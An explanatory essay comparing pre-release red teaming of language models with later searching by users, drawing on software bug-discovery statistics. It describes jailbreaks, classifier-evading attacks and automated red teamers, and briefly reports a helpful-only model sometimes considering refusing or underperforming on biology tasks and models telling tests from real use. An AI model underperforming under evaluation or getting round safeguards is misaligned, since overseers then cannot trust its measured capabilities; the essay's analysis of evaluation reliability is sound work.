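# Testing an AI Model Before Release and the Search by Its Users Afterwards

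## Testing before release and search after it

A company that builds a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, tests it before releasing it to the public. Over some days or weeks, its staff, contractors and sometimes government experts look for dangerous things the model can do and for ways around the company's protections. The company publishes the results in a document called a system card and opens the model to customers. Customers then search as well. A few attack the model deliberately, many more come across faults during ordinary work, and people in both groups post what they find online.

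A system card records what a small group of testers found in a short time before release, and a far larger group of users keeps searching afterwards. How much readers can still trust the early findings depends partly on what the testers measured and under what conditions.

### What developers test

Testing before release covers a model's capabilities, propensities and safeguards. Capabilities are what the model is able to do, such as finding a flaw in a web browser and writing a program that exploits it. Propensities are what it tends to do; a model that is able to delete a customer's files may hardly ever do so unasked. Safeguards keep the model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (smaller AI systems that scan conversations and block those that look dangerous), monitor use, and close the accounts of people who misuse the model.

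Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June 2026, describes a typical capability test. Seven chemists with PhDs worked on a novel chemical agent with the model's help, three others had only the internet, and outside experts graded the results. The comparison group let the testers measure the model's uplift, which is how much it raises a person's ability to cause harm compared with the other means that person has. Automated tests cover more cases. In one, Anthropic gave the model rough descriptions of 1,507 known flaws in open-source software and counted how many it could reproduce.

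OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation that tested the model's propensities using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the previous model. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable in every setting.

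Testers check safeguards mostly by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. The US National Security Agency began using the method in the 1980s to check the security of classified systems. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise held up to then.

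Red teamers of AI models chiefly look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by how much they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, so an attacker who needs help with a different step has to find another jailbreak. A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful requests, and is the kind that worries Anthropic most. Some narrow jailbreaks are minor because they only get an answer to a request that is probably harmless. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many such requests as a margin of safety.

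Anthropic and OpenAI define "jailbreak" differently. Anthropic includes prompts, purpose-built software, and chains of several AI agents. OpenAI means prompts that defeat a model's refusal training, and it runs its jailbreak tests without the classifiers that protect the public product. Its figures therefore measure one layer of protection, and a prompt that succeeds in the test may still fail against the product.

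Most large developers have a safety framework, a published plan for managing severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how these frameworks commonly require developers to test a model's capabilities before adding safeguards, and to assess the remaining risk once the safeguards are in place. Between these steps, developers apply a rule of the form "if the model can do this, then we must do that". For instance, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its framework, so it strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

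### Who does the testing, with what access and for how long

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in-house. It also gave outside evaluators versions of the model trained against harmful answers, versions without that training, or both. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, received early checkpoints (copies saved during training) to test capabilities and the launch version of the safeguards to red-team. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had similar arrangements. The centre used early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user, to learn how the system was built and, according to OpenAI, red-teamed it after release.

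Companies seldom publish a full account of the hours spent testing a model before release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that all parties together spent thousands of hours red teaming that model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A single tester's share could be small. One contractor, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours, all on one type of task. The UK institute described its results as interim findings "from a compressed testing window" and was still testing on the day of release.

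Testers also had limited access. Most of the contractors attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, fitted with safeguards very similar to those of Fable 5. Members of the public who competed for prizes could not connect their own programs to the model to automate their attacks, or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists both restrictions among the reasons for caution about the competition's results. Customers who pay to use a model through its programming interface, which lets other software send it requests, ordinarily face neither restriction.

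### The scale of use

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published at the end of September, puts the company's user base at 1.2 billion people a week. CTV News reported 900 million in late February. Companies also add to the traffic by building models into their own software. When ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, OpenAI was already processing more than 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute through its programming interface, or over 21 trillion a day.

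These figures don't measure search effort, which is the amount of trying that could reveal a failure, whether counted in hours, queries or money. Somebody who asks for a recipe is barely searching. But even a very small share of so many users could do a lot of searching. If one user in a hundred thousand spent an hour a week trying to get round the safeguards, that would be 12,000 people spending 12,000 hours every week, which is at least comparable with all the red teaming that Anthropic reported for Fable 5. That share is made up for illustration, and nobody has published a good estimate of the real one.

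Users also learn from one another. One of Anthropic's outside partners tried 30 different public jailbreaks on Fable 5 before its launch, all shared by earlier users of other models. Users learn from the model too, because an attacker can use a refusal to work out what to change. Some tests before release imitate this. OpenAI tests its models with automated attackers that read each answer and adjust their approach. If the attacker gets *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A larger *n* can therefore never make a model look safer, and the public makes a very large number of attempts.

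### Claims about safeguards and claims about capability

Discoveries after release are mainly new jailbreaks, which undermine a system card's claims about safeguards, and better elicitation methods, which can undermine its claims about capability. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. An elicitation gain is a rise in measured ability that comes from a better method while the model itself stays the same.

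The split exists because testers usually measure capability with the safeguards off. They often use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, because they can't measure an ability if the model refuses to use it. Anthropic organized its whole system card around this split. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. The company tested Mythos 5 to measure the underlying ability and Fable 5 to see what the general public would encounter.

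One experiment in the card produced both kinds of number. ExploitBench is a set of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and the benchmark awards up to 16 points, called flags, for progress along the way. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 flags. Anthropic then repeated the test with software that prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early. The average rose to 10.75, an elicitation gain of about 3%. Anthropic also recorded that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 episodes of this work. A jailbreak that hid the work from the classifiers would lower only the number of flagged episodes, and a cleverer way of organising the task would raise only the average score.

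The importance of a later elicitation gain depends on how close the model already was to a capability threshold. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, so in that area the case for releasing Fable 5 rests on its safeguards, and finding more ability would change little. For novel weapons, Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the threshold but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models, so a modest gain could overturn the finding. Anthropic added classifiers in that area too, so an error about capability would not by itself leave the public unprotected.

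Such gains are not unusual. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer. The UK institute said that Mythos 5 would probably have performed better in the institute's cyber tests if it had been allowed to process and produce more text.

Claims about a model's capability can't be perfectly separated from claims about its propensity. Anthropic noticed that its helpful-only model still sometimes considered refusing, or doing less than its best, on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though it did not think this changed its conclusions. A technique that overcame such reluctance would work like a jailbreak, but it would also correct the measurement of the model's capability. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests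 from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The same problem affects claims about propensity, which are also limited because users will put a model into situations that no tester thought of.

### The asymmetry argument

The asymmetry argument holds that search after release exceeds testing before it, and that findings made before release therefore deserve less trust than they seem to. Its premises are these:

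1. Testing before release is bounded in people, time and access.
2. Search after release is far larger, adapts to the defences it meets, and shares its finds.
3. Enough undiscovered failures remain for more search to find new ones.
4. Those failures bear on serious harm, and they reach people who would use them.
5. Developers cannot foresee the failures or repair them in time.

The conclusion is that pre-release findings overstate how safe a model is after release.

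Majumdar and colleagues liken red teaming to acceptance testing for ordinary software and write that no amount of it can anticipate every problem. But hours of human work may be the wrong measure of testing's limits, and those limits would matter much less if machines could do most of the searching before release. Anthropic already has an automated red teamer, built on a helpful-only model, that can spend up to 400 turns on one task and go back whenever a classifier blocks it.

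The second premise would fail if almost none of the billion users were searching, or if the skilled ones kept their discoveries to themselves.

Models may differ in whether enough failures remain to be found. Anthropic thinks it likely that somebody will eventually find universal jailbreaks. But a model could have so few failures left, or such obscure ones, that even extensive further search would find only what testers already knew.

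A failure may also be real but matter little. A jailbreak can unlock something that a weaker model or an ordinary search engine readily provides, and the hobbyist who finds it may mean no harm. The severity scale that Anthropic has drafted with other companies gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools do, however easy the jailbreak is to use.

The argument could fail even if all its earlier steps hold, because the developer may learn of a jailbreak and block it before anyone uses it to do damage. Developers can do this only while the model runs on computers they control. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot monitor or recall the copies.

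The conclusion also depends on what the original finding was. Anthropic wrote that it expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". That claim applies to a stated amount of search effort, so a jailbreak that took a skilled team two months would not contradict it. Anyone who read it as a promise that the classifiers would hold against everybody indefinitely would have been misled.

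## How discoveries grow with search effort

The third premise of the asymmetry argument is that enough undiscovered failures remain for more search to find new ones. The number it finds depends on how much the failures vary in how hard they are to find. If all of them are equally hard, ten times the search gives roughly ten times the discoveries, and two searchers rarely find the same failure. If some are easy and others extremely hard, searchers keep finding the same easy ones, and new discoveries slow down. Most of the mathematics comes from research on bugs in ordinary software.

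### When every bug is equally hard to find

Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), imagined a large program, such as Windows 2000, with a million bugs. A tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. An attacker with a day job tests the program for 1,000 hours a year. The defender, who has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, tests it for 10 million hours a year.

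With a million bugs to find, testing turns up one for every 1,000 hours of work. In a year, the attacker therefore finds about one bug in 1,000 hours, and the defender finds about 10,000 in 10 million hours. That is only 1% of the total, so the chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is about 1%. Anderson gave 100,000 bugs and 10%, both ten times too high for his starting figures. Correcting the error makes his point stronger. He also wrote that the defender would find the attacker's bug after ten years, but the chance of that is only about 10%, and by then the attacker would have found about nine more. To have an even chance of finding one particular bug, the defender would need roughly 690 million hours, or 69 years at the same pace.

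Anderson considered three things that might help the defender. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. The attacker would then need 100 times as many hours to find a useful one, and could get them by recruiting volunteers or trading with other attackers, but the defender's chance of having already found that bug would still be 1%. Second, a single fix might remove many bugs at once, as a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a running program) could do for some common programming errors. Third, the developers could make the security-critical part of the program so small that testers could find every bug in it. Anderson thought this unlikely to happen soon, because it would make work harder for application developers.

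The defender in this example loses despite doing 10,000 times as much testing as the attacker. A company whose users search more than its testers did is in an even worse position.

### When bugs differ in difficulty

Anderson assumed for simplicity that all bugs were equally hard to find, and later called this example an extreme case in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002). In real programs, some bugs turn up within minutes while others go unnoticed for years. Brady, Anderson and Ball worked out how testing improves a large program with bugs of varying difficulty in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999).

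Let Eᵢ be the rate at which random testing triggers bug i, per hour. The probability that the bug survives t hours of testing is exp(−Eᵢt). If the developers fix each bug as soon as it appears, the rate at which further testing produces failures is a sum over all the original bugs:

failure rate after t hours = Σ Eᵢ exp(−Eᵢt)

Each term is the rate at which a bug causes failures, multiplied by the chance that it is still there. Easy bugs add little to the sum because testers have almost certainly removed them. Very hard bugs are still there but hardly ever cause a failure. Most of the sum comes from bugs that take about t hours to find. After 1,000 hours of testing, the remaining failures come mainly from 1,000-hour bugs. After 10,000 hours they come mainly from 10,000-hour bugs, each of which causes failures a tenth as often. If the program started with similar numbers of both, its failure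 rate has dropped to about a tenth. More generally:

failure rate after t hours ≈ K/t

K is a constant that depends on the program. The law holds exactly if every tenfold range of difficulty contains the same number of bugs, about 2.3K. The density of bugs with rate E is then K/E, and the integral of E × (K/E) × exp(−Et) over all values of E is K/t.

Brady and colleagues developed this model to explain a pattern that E. N. Adams had found in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. The failure rate of those systems fell as K/t, much more slowly than it would for a program with a single bug. The model also fit Adams's data on bug difficulty well for the harder bugs. Among the easier bugs, the number of bugs rose more steeply with difficulty. In that range, total discoveries would grow with about the square root of the testing time, so ten times the testing would roughly triple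 them.

Integrating the failure rate gives the number of new discoveries between t₁ and t₂ hours of testing:

new discoveries ≈ K ln(t₂/t₁)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a given K, the number of new discoveries depends only on the ratio of the two times. If K is 5, raising the total from 5,000 hours to 50,000 takes 45,000 hours and produces 11 or 12 new discoveries. The next 11 or 12 take another 450,000 hours.

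In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) found much the same growth in experiments with fuzzers, programs that feed other software huge numbers of partly random inputs and watch for crashes. They tested almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Finding each additional vulnerability required multiplying the number of machines, while finding the known ones again in half the time required only doubling it. With 512 machines instead of one, the time needed to crash the same 166 programs dropped from almost six hours to less than a minute.

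Böhme and Falk used an imaginary case to show how many more machines it takes to keep finding bugs. In it, Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it uses 100 times as many, or 2.5 million, for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker who wanted to find five more would need about 100 times as many machines again, or 250 million.

Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by treating a six-hour run on one machine as a 45-minute run on eight, which assumes that machines can work together without any loss of efficiency. They could count vulnerabilities directly in only one set of 25 programs, each with a known flaw. Elsewhere they counted crashes or newly reached code. For those 25 programs, the logarithmic curve explained over 97% of the variation. Discoveries grew even more slowly in a few other programs. For example, eight machines reached as much of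 the code of the network tool Wireshark in 45 minutes as 64 did.

Böhme and Falk also simulated the process, drawing the difficulties of 1,000 bugs evenly from a logarithmic scale, the same distribution that produces the K/t law. Discoveries again grew logarithmically. They note that the law fails if all bugs are equally likely to be found, or if only one bug exists.

### Telling the two cases apart

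Suppose testers find 20 failures in an AI model before release, and users then search 100 times as much. Say the model has 200,000 failures in the equal-difficulty case, and K is 5 in the varied-difficulty case. These invented numbers show how much the two cases differ.

| | Equal difficulty | Varied difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| New failures that users find | About 1,990 | About 23 |
| Overlap if a second team of the same size also finds 20 | Almost certainly none | 16 or 17 |
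| Failures seen exactly once, as search grows | Rise in step with search at first | Stay at about 5 |

The third premise is true in both cases, but it supports the asymmetry argument much more strongly if failures are equally hard to find. The testers' 20 discoveries would then be a tiny sample of what users will meet. If difficulty varies, users would roughly double the list, mostly with failures that a typical user would almost never meet by chance, though a determined attacker may need only one of them.

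The most direct evidence would be how often independent searchers find the same flaw. Researchers have measured this rediscovery for conventional software. A company could measure it for an AI model by giving two teams the same task, keeping them apart, and comparing the flaws they find.

A graph of discoveries against search effort would also help. It should be a straight line if all flaws are equally hard to find, at least until searchers have found a good part of the total, and should flatten if difficulty varies. However, most records show discoveries against calendar time. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) describes a study by Rescorla that modelled discoveries in two web servers, Apache and IIS, as roughly linear over time, and concluded that finding and fixing flaws may not do much for security. But discoveries can be steady over time whether difficulty is equal or varies. If the amount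 of searching doubles every year, the logarithmic law also gives the same number of discoveries each year. New code can also keep the rate steady by adding flaws as developers remove old ones.

Counting failures seen exactly once partly avoids this problem. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) reports a similar count from fuzzing Freetype2, which draws fonts. It counts the test inputs that had reached code no other input had. There were 71 after one minute and 59 after 24 hours, a run 1,440 times as long. The K/t law predicts a nearly constant count like this. For Libpng, which handles images, the count fell from 44 to 6, so the fuzzer was running out of new code to reach. Each result comes from a single run, and reaching new code is not the same as finding a new bug. Still, the results suggest that even two ordinary programs can differ a lot in how much is left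 to find.

How fast discoveries grow also depends on what counts as one failure. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), running an automated search for attacks on an AI agent five times as long produced over five times as many successful attacks, but they all belonged to the same four types. Similarly, counting individual jailbreak prompts will make the supply of jailbreaks look far larger than counting the underlying techniques.

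### Insiders and outsiders

An expert tester probably finds much more in an hour than an ordinary user does. Anderson's 2002 paper models this difference for commercial software, where the company's testers can read the source code but outsiders can only try inputs and see what happens. If each bug takes an outsider λ times as long to find, λ hours of outsider testing are equivalent to one hour of insider testing. After t hours of insider testing, an outsider meets new failures at a rate of K/(λt) an hour. Anderson argued that even if λ were 100, tens of thousands of outsiders would quickly accomplish far more than a few dozen insiders.

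The same calculation for an AI model needs assumed figures. Suppose experts spend 5,000 hours testing it and are 100 times as efficient as ordinary users, so their work equals 500,000 user hours. Suppose also that the model has 1.2 billion weekly users, as OpenAI's products do, and that one in 10,000 spends an hour a week trying to make it fail. Those 120,000 people would match the experts' effort in a little over four weeks. If only one in 100,000 did this, it would take about 42 weeks.

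Users who search as much as the experts did may still find fewer failures. If all failures were equally hard to find, users would make about as many new discoveries in those four weeks as the experts made before release. If difficulty varied, they would make K ln 2, which is three or four if K is 5. After a year, the 120,000 users would have searched 12.5 times as much as the experts. They would have found about 12.5 times as many failures as the experts if difficulty were equal, but only about 13 new ones if it varied. To keep the year's new failures below one when difficulty varies, the experts would have needed about 280,000 hours of searching before release instead of 5,000. Only automated testing is likely to do that much work in a few weeks.

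Anderson also explained why a company might sensibly stop testing well before then. Its salaried testers find fewer bugs as time goes on, so each discovery costs more. Eventually that cost exceeds the damage that the remaining bugs could do in a trial release, and the company hands the product to outsiders, who cost much less. For an AI model, when to stop depends on how much damage a single missed failure could do.

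Users may find more than these figures suggest, because testers tend to concentrate on what they know. Brady and colleagues considered a team that spends all its time on one tenth of a program. That part becomes as reliable as if the team had run ten times as many random tests across the whole program, but the other nine tenths remain untested, and the team's failure rate is almost no evidence of how reliable they are. In Brady and colleagues' experience, a program that one tester had apparently cleaned up often showed important bugs quite quickly when somebody else tried it.

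However, no single value of λ fits every failure. Some failures may appear only when a specialist asks the right question, which amateurs might never ask even in a great many hours of trying. For those failures λ could be in the millions, and the experts' head start would last much longer.

The formulas also assume that the difficulty of finding each failure doesn't change over time. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about their results, one replied that better methods can reduce the effort needed to find bugs by orders of magnitude. If a technique makes every remaining failure ten times easier to find, an hour of search finds as much as ten hours would have before, and discoveries that had slowed speed up again. Sharing discoveries also helps. In a preliminary experiment, Böhme and Falk ran up to 32 fuzzers that learn from their successes. The fuzzers reached far more new code when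 they shared useful inputs than when each kept its own collection. Without sharing, they did little better than fuzzers that learned nothing. People who publish their jailbreaks are similarly sharing useful inputs with other searchers.

### Estimating the risk that remains

Before they stop, testers want to know the residual risk, the chance that the next test or use reveals a kind of failure not seen before. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate such a chance while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations.

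The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tests the method on a simulation of the wartime problem, in which German operators chose three-letter keys from a book and picked some more often than others. The 2,000 simulated messages contained 1,009 different keys, 802 of which appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next message would have a new key was therefore 802/2,000, or 40.1%. In another 1,000 messages, 41.2% had keys absent from the original 2,000.

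The method works because the rarest kinds of failure already seen are a good guide to the even rarer ones still unseen. If difficulty varies as the K/t law requires, about K failures will have appeared exactly once after t hours. Dividing by t gives K/t, so the method agrees with the law.

When observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution, the estimate's error has a guaranteed limit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a version of this guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz. With N observations, the estimate is within 1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N) of the true value with probability at least 1 − γ. For 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, the limit is about five percentage points. The estimate will often be closer than this, but the guaranteed limit is far too wide to help a company worried about a failure that happens once in a million conversations.

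Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the method to software testing by comparing testing with ecology. An ecologist in a rain forest catches insects, sorts them into species, and estimates how many species are missing from the collection. A tester can treat each input as an insect and the path it takes through the program as its species. This helps when testing has found no bugs, because the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of finding one would then be zero, however short the test. The tester can estimate the chance of seeing new behaviour instead. Any input that triggers a new bug also counts as new behaviour, so the chance of finding a new bug can't be higher than the chance of seeing new behaviour.

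The estimate can be far too high. Lee and Böhme give an example in which one test input follows a long, rarely used path and reaches about 1,000 new pieces of code. The estimate then rises to 10.21 new pieces per test, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1. They got better results by counting that input once, however much new code it reached. On eight real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of the standard method's.

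When the search adapts, the Good-Turing estimate of the remaining risk tends to be too low, which is more dangerous than an estimate that is too high. Many fuzzers save every input that reaches new code and then try variations on it, which can lead them to bugs they were very unlikely to find before. The chance of finding a given bug therefore rises during the run, but the estimate gives full weight to the early tests, when that chance was much smaller. Böhme reported good results with an adaptive fuzzer in 2018, but Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, concluded that the usual estimates substantially understate the risk. An engineer who relied on them might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of safety they appeared to show.

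People who attack AI models also adapt, by learning from refusals and from one another. An estimate from tests before release reflects the testers' methods at the time, and users who have had months to learn may have a much higher chance of success. Correcting for adaptation is hard even with fuzzers, where every step is recorded. Lee and Böhme used eight programs to test three estimators designed for adaptive search. One underestimated the risk by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and the other two usually overestimated it by a factor of more than ten.

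## What happened with conventional software after release

For decades, developers of operating systems and web browsers have recorded the security flaws people reported after release, so the third premise can be checked against real products. In unchanged code, new discoveries do become rarer, but only over many years, and every update can add new flaws.

### Old code slowly gets safer

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter collected the vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) reported in it over 7.5 years and fifteen versions, and traced each to the version that introduced it. Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were already in the first version they studied, from May 1998. At least 61% of the code in the last version also dated from then, so the old code's share of the vulnerabilities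 was roughly in proportion to its size. The developers had audited the system and repaired many flaws before the study began, yet it still took more than two and a half years for half of the 87 to be reported.

Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and only a logarithmic one, similar to the K/t law, fit acceptably. In that model, the rate of reports fell from 0.051 a day at the start to 0.024 at the end. If people searched at a steady pace, the K/t law would predict that decline for code that had already had six or seven years' worth of searching when the study began. The model's estimate was that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws by the end, which would leave about 40. That estimate is unreliable because logarithmic growth never levels off, so there is no final total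 to take a percentage of.

Ozment and Schechter didn't know how much people had searched for flaws or how skilled those people were, so declining interest in OpenBSD could also explain the fall. Rescorla had earlier found no convincing decline in three of the four operating systems he studied, but Ozment and Schechter point out that his database did not reliably record when each flaw first appeared.

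Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. They collected 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. In both products, the number of vulnerabilities per line of code generally fell from one release to the next, but in newly written code it fluctuated with no clear trend. The products improved because developers repaired old flaws, and there was little sign that they had learned to write safer code.

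Part of this decline may be an illusion, because the count for each release includes only the flaws found so far, and people have had less time to search the latest releases. Flaws can stay hidden for years. Half of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities lasted more than 477 days before a fix came out, and a tenth lasted more than 7.3 years. The figures for Firefox were 308 days and 4.2 years.

Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, counted security repairs to Mozilla's programs, which include Firefox, and to two widely used server programs, Apache httpd and Tomcat. They found no decline, apart from a sharp drop in Mozilla's repairs after 2007, which probably occurred because its developers had moved their work to a different code archive. They concluded that easily fixable vulnerabilities did not seem to be running out. This is compatible with the OpenBSD result, because Neuhaus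 and Plattner counted repairs to flaws of any age, including those in new code, whereas Ozment and Schechter followed one body of old code.

### The quiet period after release

In 2010, Clark, Frei and colleagues reported in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* that discoveries of flaws often start slowly after a software release, although they should come fastest then if searchers find the easiest flaws first. They studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs and counted only vulnerabilities for which somebody had demonstrated a practical attack. The median time from release to the first such vulnerability was 110 days. In 62% of releases, this time was longer than the time between the first vulnerability and the second. Clark and colleagues named this slow start the honeymoon effect.

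If vulnerabilities turned up at random at a constant average rate, the first wait would be longer than the second about half the time. The effect is therefore real but moderate. It is still the opposite of what developers would expect if a new release were full of easy-to-find flaws.

Clark and colleagues think the main cause is that attackers have to learn a system before they can break it. About 77% of the first vulnerabilities also affected earlier versions, so they had gone unnoticed in at least one earlier release and can't have been very easy to find. The honeymoon was also shorter, relative to the next gap, when the flaw was in code that attackers had already been able to study. However, the data can't separate learning from other causes. A first discovery may give attackers tools for finding the next, or draw more of them to a product that now looks weak.

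The effect also shrinks when known flaws are included. About a fifth of the first vulnerabilities were already public when the new version came out, and the developer had released it without fixing them. Counting these cases reduced the median wait to 83 days, and the wait was then typically no longer than the gap that followed.

New language models rarely go even 83 days without a jailbreak. Users often announce one within days of a release, and sometimes within hours. The comparison is loose, because an attack on a browser can take over somebody's computer, while many jailbreaks only produce one unwanted answer. But if attackers' familiarity with a system ends its honeymoon, a chatbot's should be short, because a person who has attacked one chatbot already knows how to talk to the next and can start with prompts that worked before. The closest precedent is the software that shipped with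 flaws its attackers already knew.

Because of the honeymoon, a clean record in the first few months is weak evidence that ordinary software is secure. This is consistent with the K/t law, which relates discoveries to search effort, because a new product may get little skilled searching at first.

### How often two people find the same flaw

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) measured rediscovery using the bug records of four products. They counted vulnerabilities that at least two separate parties had reported, and left out the less severe ones.

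| Product | Vulnerabilities | Share reported by two or more parties |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption software) | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

The true rates are probably higher. People have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public, so the records mostly cover the short time between the first report and the fix. They also miss some cases within that time. For example, the Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL for about two years before two groups found it within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. But some rediscoveries may not be independent, because researchers follow one another's work, and one person's success in part of a program can lead others to look there.

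*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organization RAND, reported much lower figures. Ablon and Bogart used a private group's data on more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability), collected over 14 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the vulnerabilities in the group's stock. The figure was 0.87% for a typical 90 days and 40% for the full 14 years. Ablon and Bogart estimated that a vulnerability lasted 6.9 years on average before it became public.

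Both sets of figures met with objections. The first version of the Harvard study by Herr and colleagues put the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20% within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, then admitted that many of the duplicate reports for Chrome came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. They also withdrew a suggestion in the original abstract that rediscovery of flaws in secret US government stockpiles might account for up to a third of the previously unknown vulnerabilities detected in use each year. The table above gives the corrected rates.

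Herr and colleagues still think RAND's figures are too low. They object that only about 127 of RAND's vulnerabilities had usable dates, and that nobody else can check the data because they remain secret. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an exploit seller said the average life of a vulnerability was closer to one year than seven.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each study measured. Herr and colleagues looked at people who report flaws to the same developer, often after using similar tools. Ablon and Bogart compared a private group with the public, and suggest that the two may look for different flaws in different ways. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that critics of government secrecy worry most about a hostile government finding the same flaw and keeping it secret too. RAND's data can't directly show how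 often that happens.

Even the lower figures seem too high for a vast supply of equally hidden flaws, because two searchers would then almost never find the same one. But they are also far below the overlap of about 80% in the earlier example, where two equal teams searched for flaws of varying difficulty. Real searchers differ in skill, choose different places to look and seldom search equally hard, so we can't tell from these rates which model is closer to the truth.

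Ablon and Bogart give two possible explanations for a low overlap. Vulnerabilities may be so plentiful that an attacker who loses one can easily find another, or so hard to find that few people succeed. The first supports the asymmetry argument much better than the second.

The most serious flaws may also be the least likely to be found by more than one searcher. Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws, gave Herr and colleagues its figures. Among its most severe vulnerabilities, 16.9% had more than one finder, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two severity categories. If AI models are similar, agreement between two teams on minor failures would be little help in judging whether both had missed a major one.

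### More searchers and new methods

Bug bounties, such as Bugcrowd's programmes, show what happens when a company invites more people to search. The programmer Eric Raymond claimed that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) examined this idea in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, using data from bug bounties, and found that each researcher could expect to discover only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. This fits Brady and colleagues' experience that a new tester quickly finds bugs in software that somebody else has apparently cleaned up. A company that wants more discoveries should therefore do better by recruiting new people than by asking the same ones to keep looking.

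Outsiders can also report a larger share of severe flaws than of flaws in general. Herr and colleagues describe an earlier study of Chrome and Firefox in which the companies' own staff reported most of the vulnerabilities, but by 2012 outsiders were reporting more of the critical ones in Chrome.

People have since begun using AI models to search for flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The flaw was about as old as the first version that Ozment and Schechter studied, and developers unusually concerned with security had missed it despite decades of scrutiny. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

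The two old flaws show that a falling rate of reports partly reflects the limits of the methods people were using. Five million runs of an unsuitable test did less to find the mistake than one reading of the code by a searcher able to recognize it. Two flaws are not enough, however, to show how many remain.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Programmers can usually remove a software flaw exactly. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023) studied published vulnerabilities that developers fixed within a year. The median fix took 34 days and a single commit (one recorded set of changes to the code). Neuhaus and Plattner likewise found that most vulnerabilities needed only one repair. A language model has no faulty line of code that a developer can correct to remove a jailbreak. The developer can retrain the model or adjust a classifier, but the attack may still work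 occasionally, or work again after a small change in wording. Discoveries may therefore not reduce the number of remaining failures in a model the way they did in OpenBSD.

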